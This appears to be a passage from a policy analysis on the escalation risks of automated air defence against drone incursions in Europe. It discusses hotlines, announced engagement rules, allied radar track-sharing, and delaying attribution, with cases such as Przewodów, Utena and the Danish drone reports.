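Automation shortens the time for discussion before the first shot. The wargame teams' 30 minutes for discussion came after an aircraft had gone down. In one team that had lost a crew, an officer argued for moving forces into position first and using them only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. His colleagues heard the argument and overruled him. That discussion can still take place after an automatic gun fires, as long as people still decide on retaliation. But if many such guns fire within minutes, leaders may face several clashes before they know what happened in the first. A country can limit this danger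 by automating close defence of a base while requiring political approval for strikes on another state.

### Warnings, announced rules and shared tracks

Communication between opponents has worked even when relations were poor. Belarus warned Poland during the September 2025 drone incursion, and Poland's chief of general staff, Wiesław Kukuła, called the warning useful (Petrenko and Pavliuk, 2025, *Belarus shared drone movement data with Poland overnight*). Poland also told Belarus about drones flying towards it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus and Poland share military information despite worsening political relations*. Kukuła was surprised that Belarus cooperated while tension on the land border was so high.

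A hotline can carry such a warning faster than diplomats can arrange a meeting. It can also let one side say it has lost control of a drone before the other side decides an attack has begun. Russia offered Poland consultations after the September incursion, according to Michigan Public (2025), but the offer came hours later, too late to help anyone decide whether to fire.

States still need to check the warnings they receive. In May 2026 Belarus gave Lithuania and Latvia identical information about a possible drone, according to The Baltic Times' *Belarus warned Latvia and Lithuania of potential drone approaching their airspace* (2026). Radar confirmed an object in Lithuania, but Latvia detected no foreign drone in its airspace. If the two countries had passed the information to each other, their software might have counted one report twice. Automatic weapons should therefore not fire on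 a neighbour's warning alone.

Announced rules can prevent a different misunderstanding. If a state publishes which zones are closed and says it will shoot at drones inside them, its neighbour can interpret a shot as the application of a known rule, and can keep its own drones further away. But an opponent also learns where the limits are and can fly just outside them. The state can still keep secret the exact height, speed or confidence score at which a weapon responds.

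Sharing tracks between allies helped Estonia, because Latvia's early detection gave it time to respond and Latvia's control centre guided the jets to the drone. Linked radars can also show where an intruder crossed several borders, which is better evidence of its origin than one country's last few minutes of tracking. But few allies can track a drone all the way from its launch site, and jamming may have changed its route long before it reached NATO airspace. After the undetected Utena drone, Lithuania pressed its air force to connect newly delivered radars to the rest of its network.

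Delaying attribution gives investigators time to examine wreckage, navigation data and radio signals. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. If Poland had retaliated against Russia that night, it would have attacked the wrong country. Lithuania took four days after the Utena crash to confirm publicly that the drone was Ukrainian, and the delay caused no known military harm.

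If a government stays silent while investigators work, rumours and hostile claims spread. Denmark's prime minister described the reported drone flights of September 2025 as an attack on critical infrastructure and did not rule out Russian involvement (Szymański, *Drones over Denmark*, 2025). Police later could not establish that drones had been over Copenhagen Airport at all. A government can warn the public as soon as radar detects a possible drone and publish its time and route, while saying that it does not yet know who sent it. In the Estonian case, officials called the drone "likely" Ukrainian on the first day. More than six months later, the defence minister said that the surviving parts of the drones found in Estonia had given no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace.
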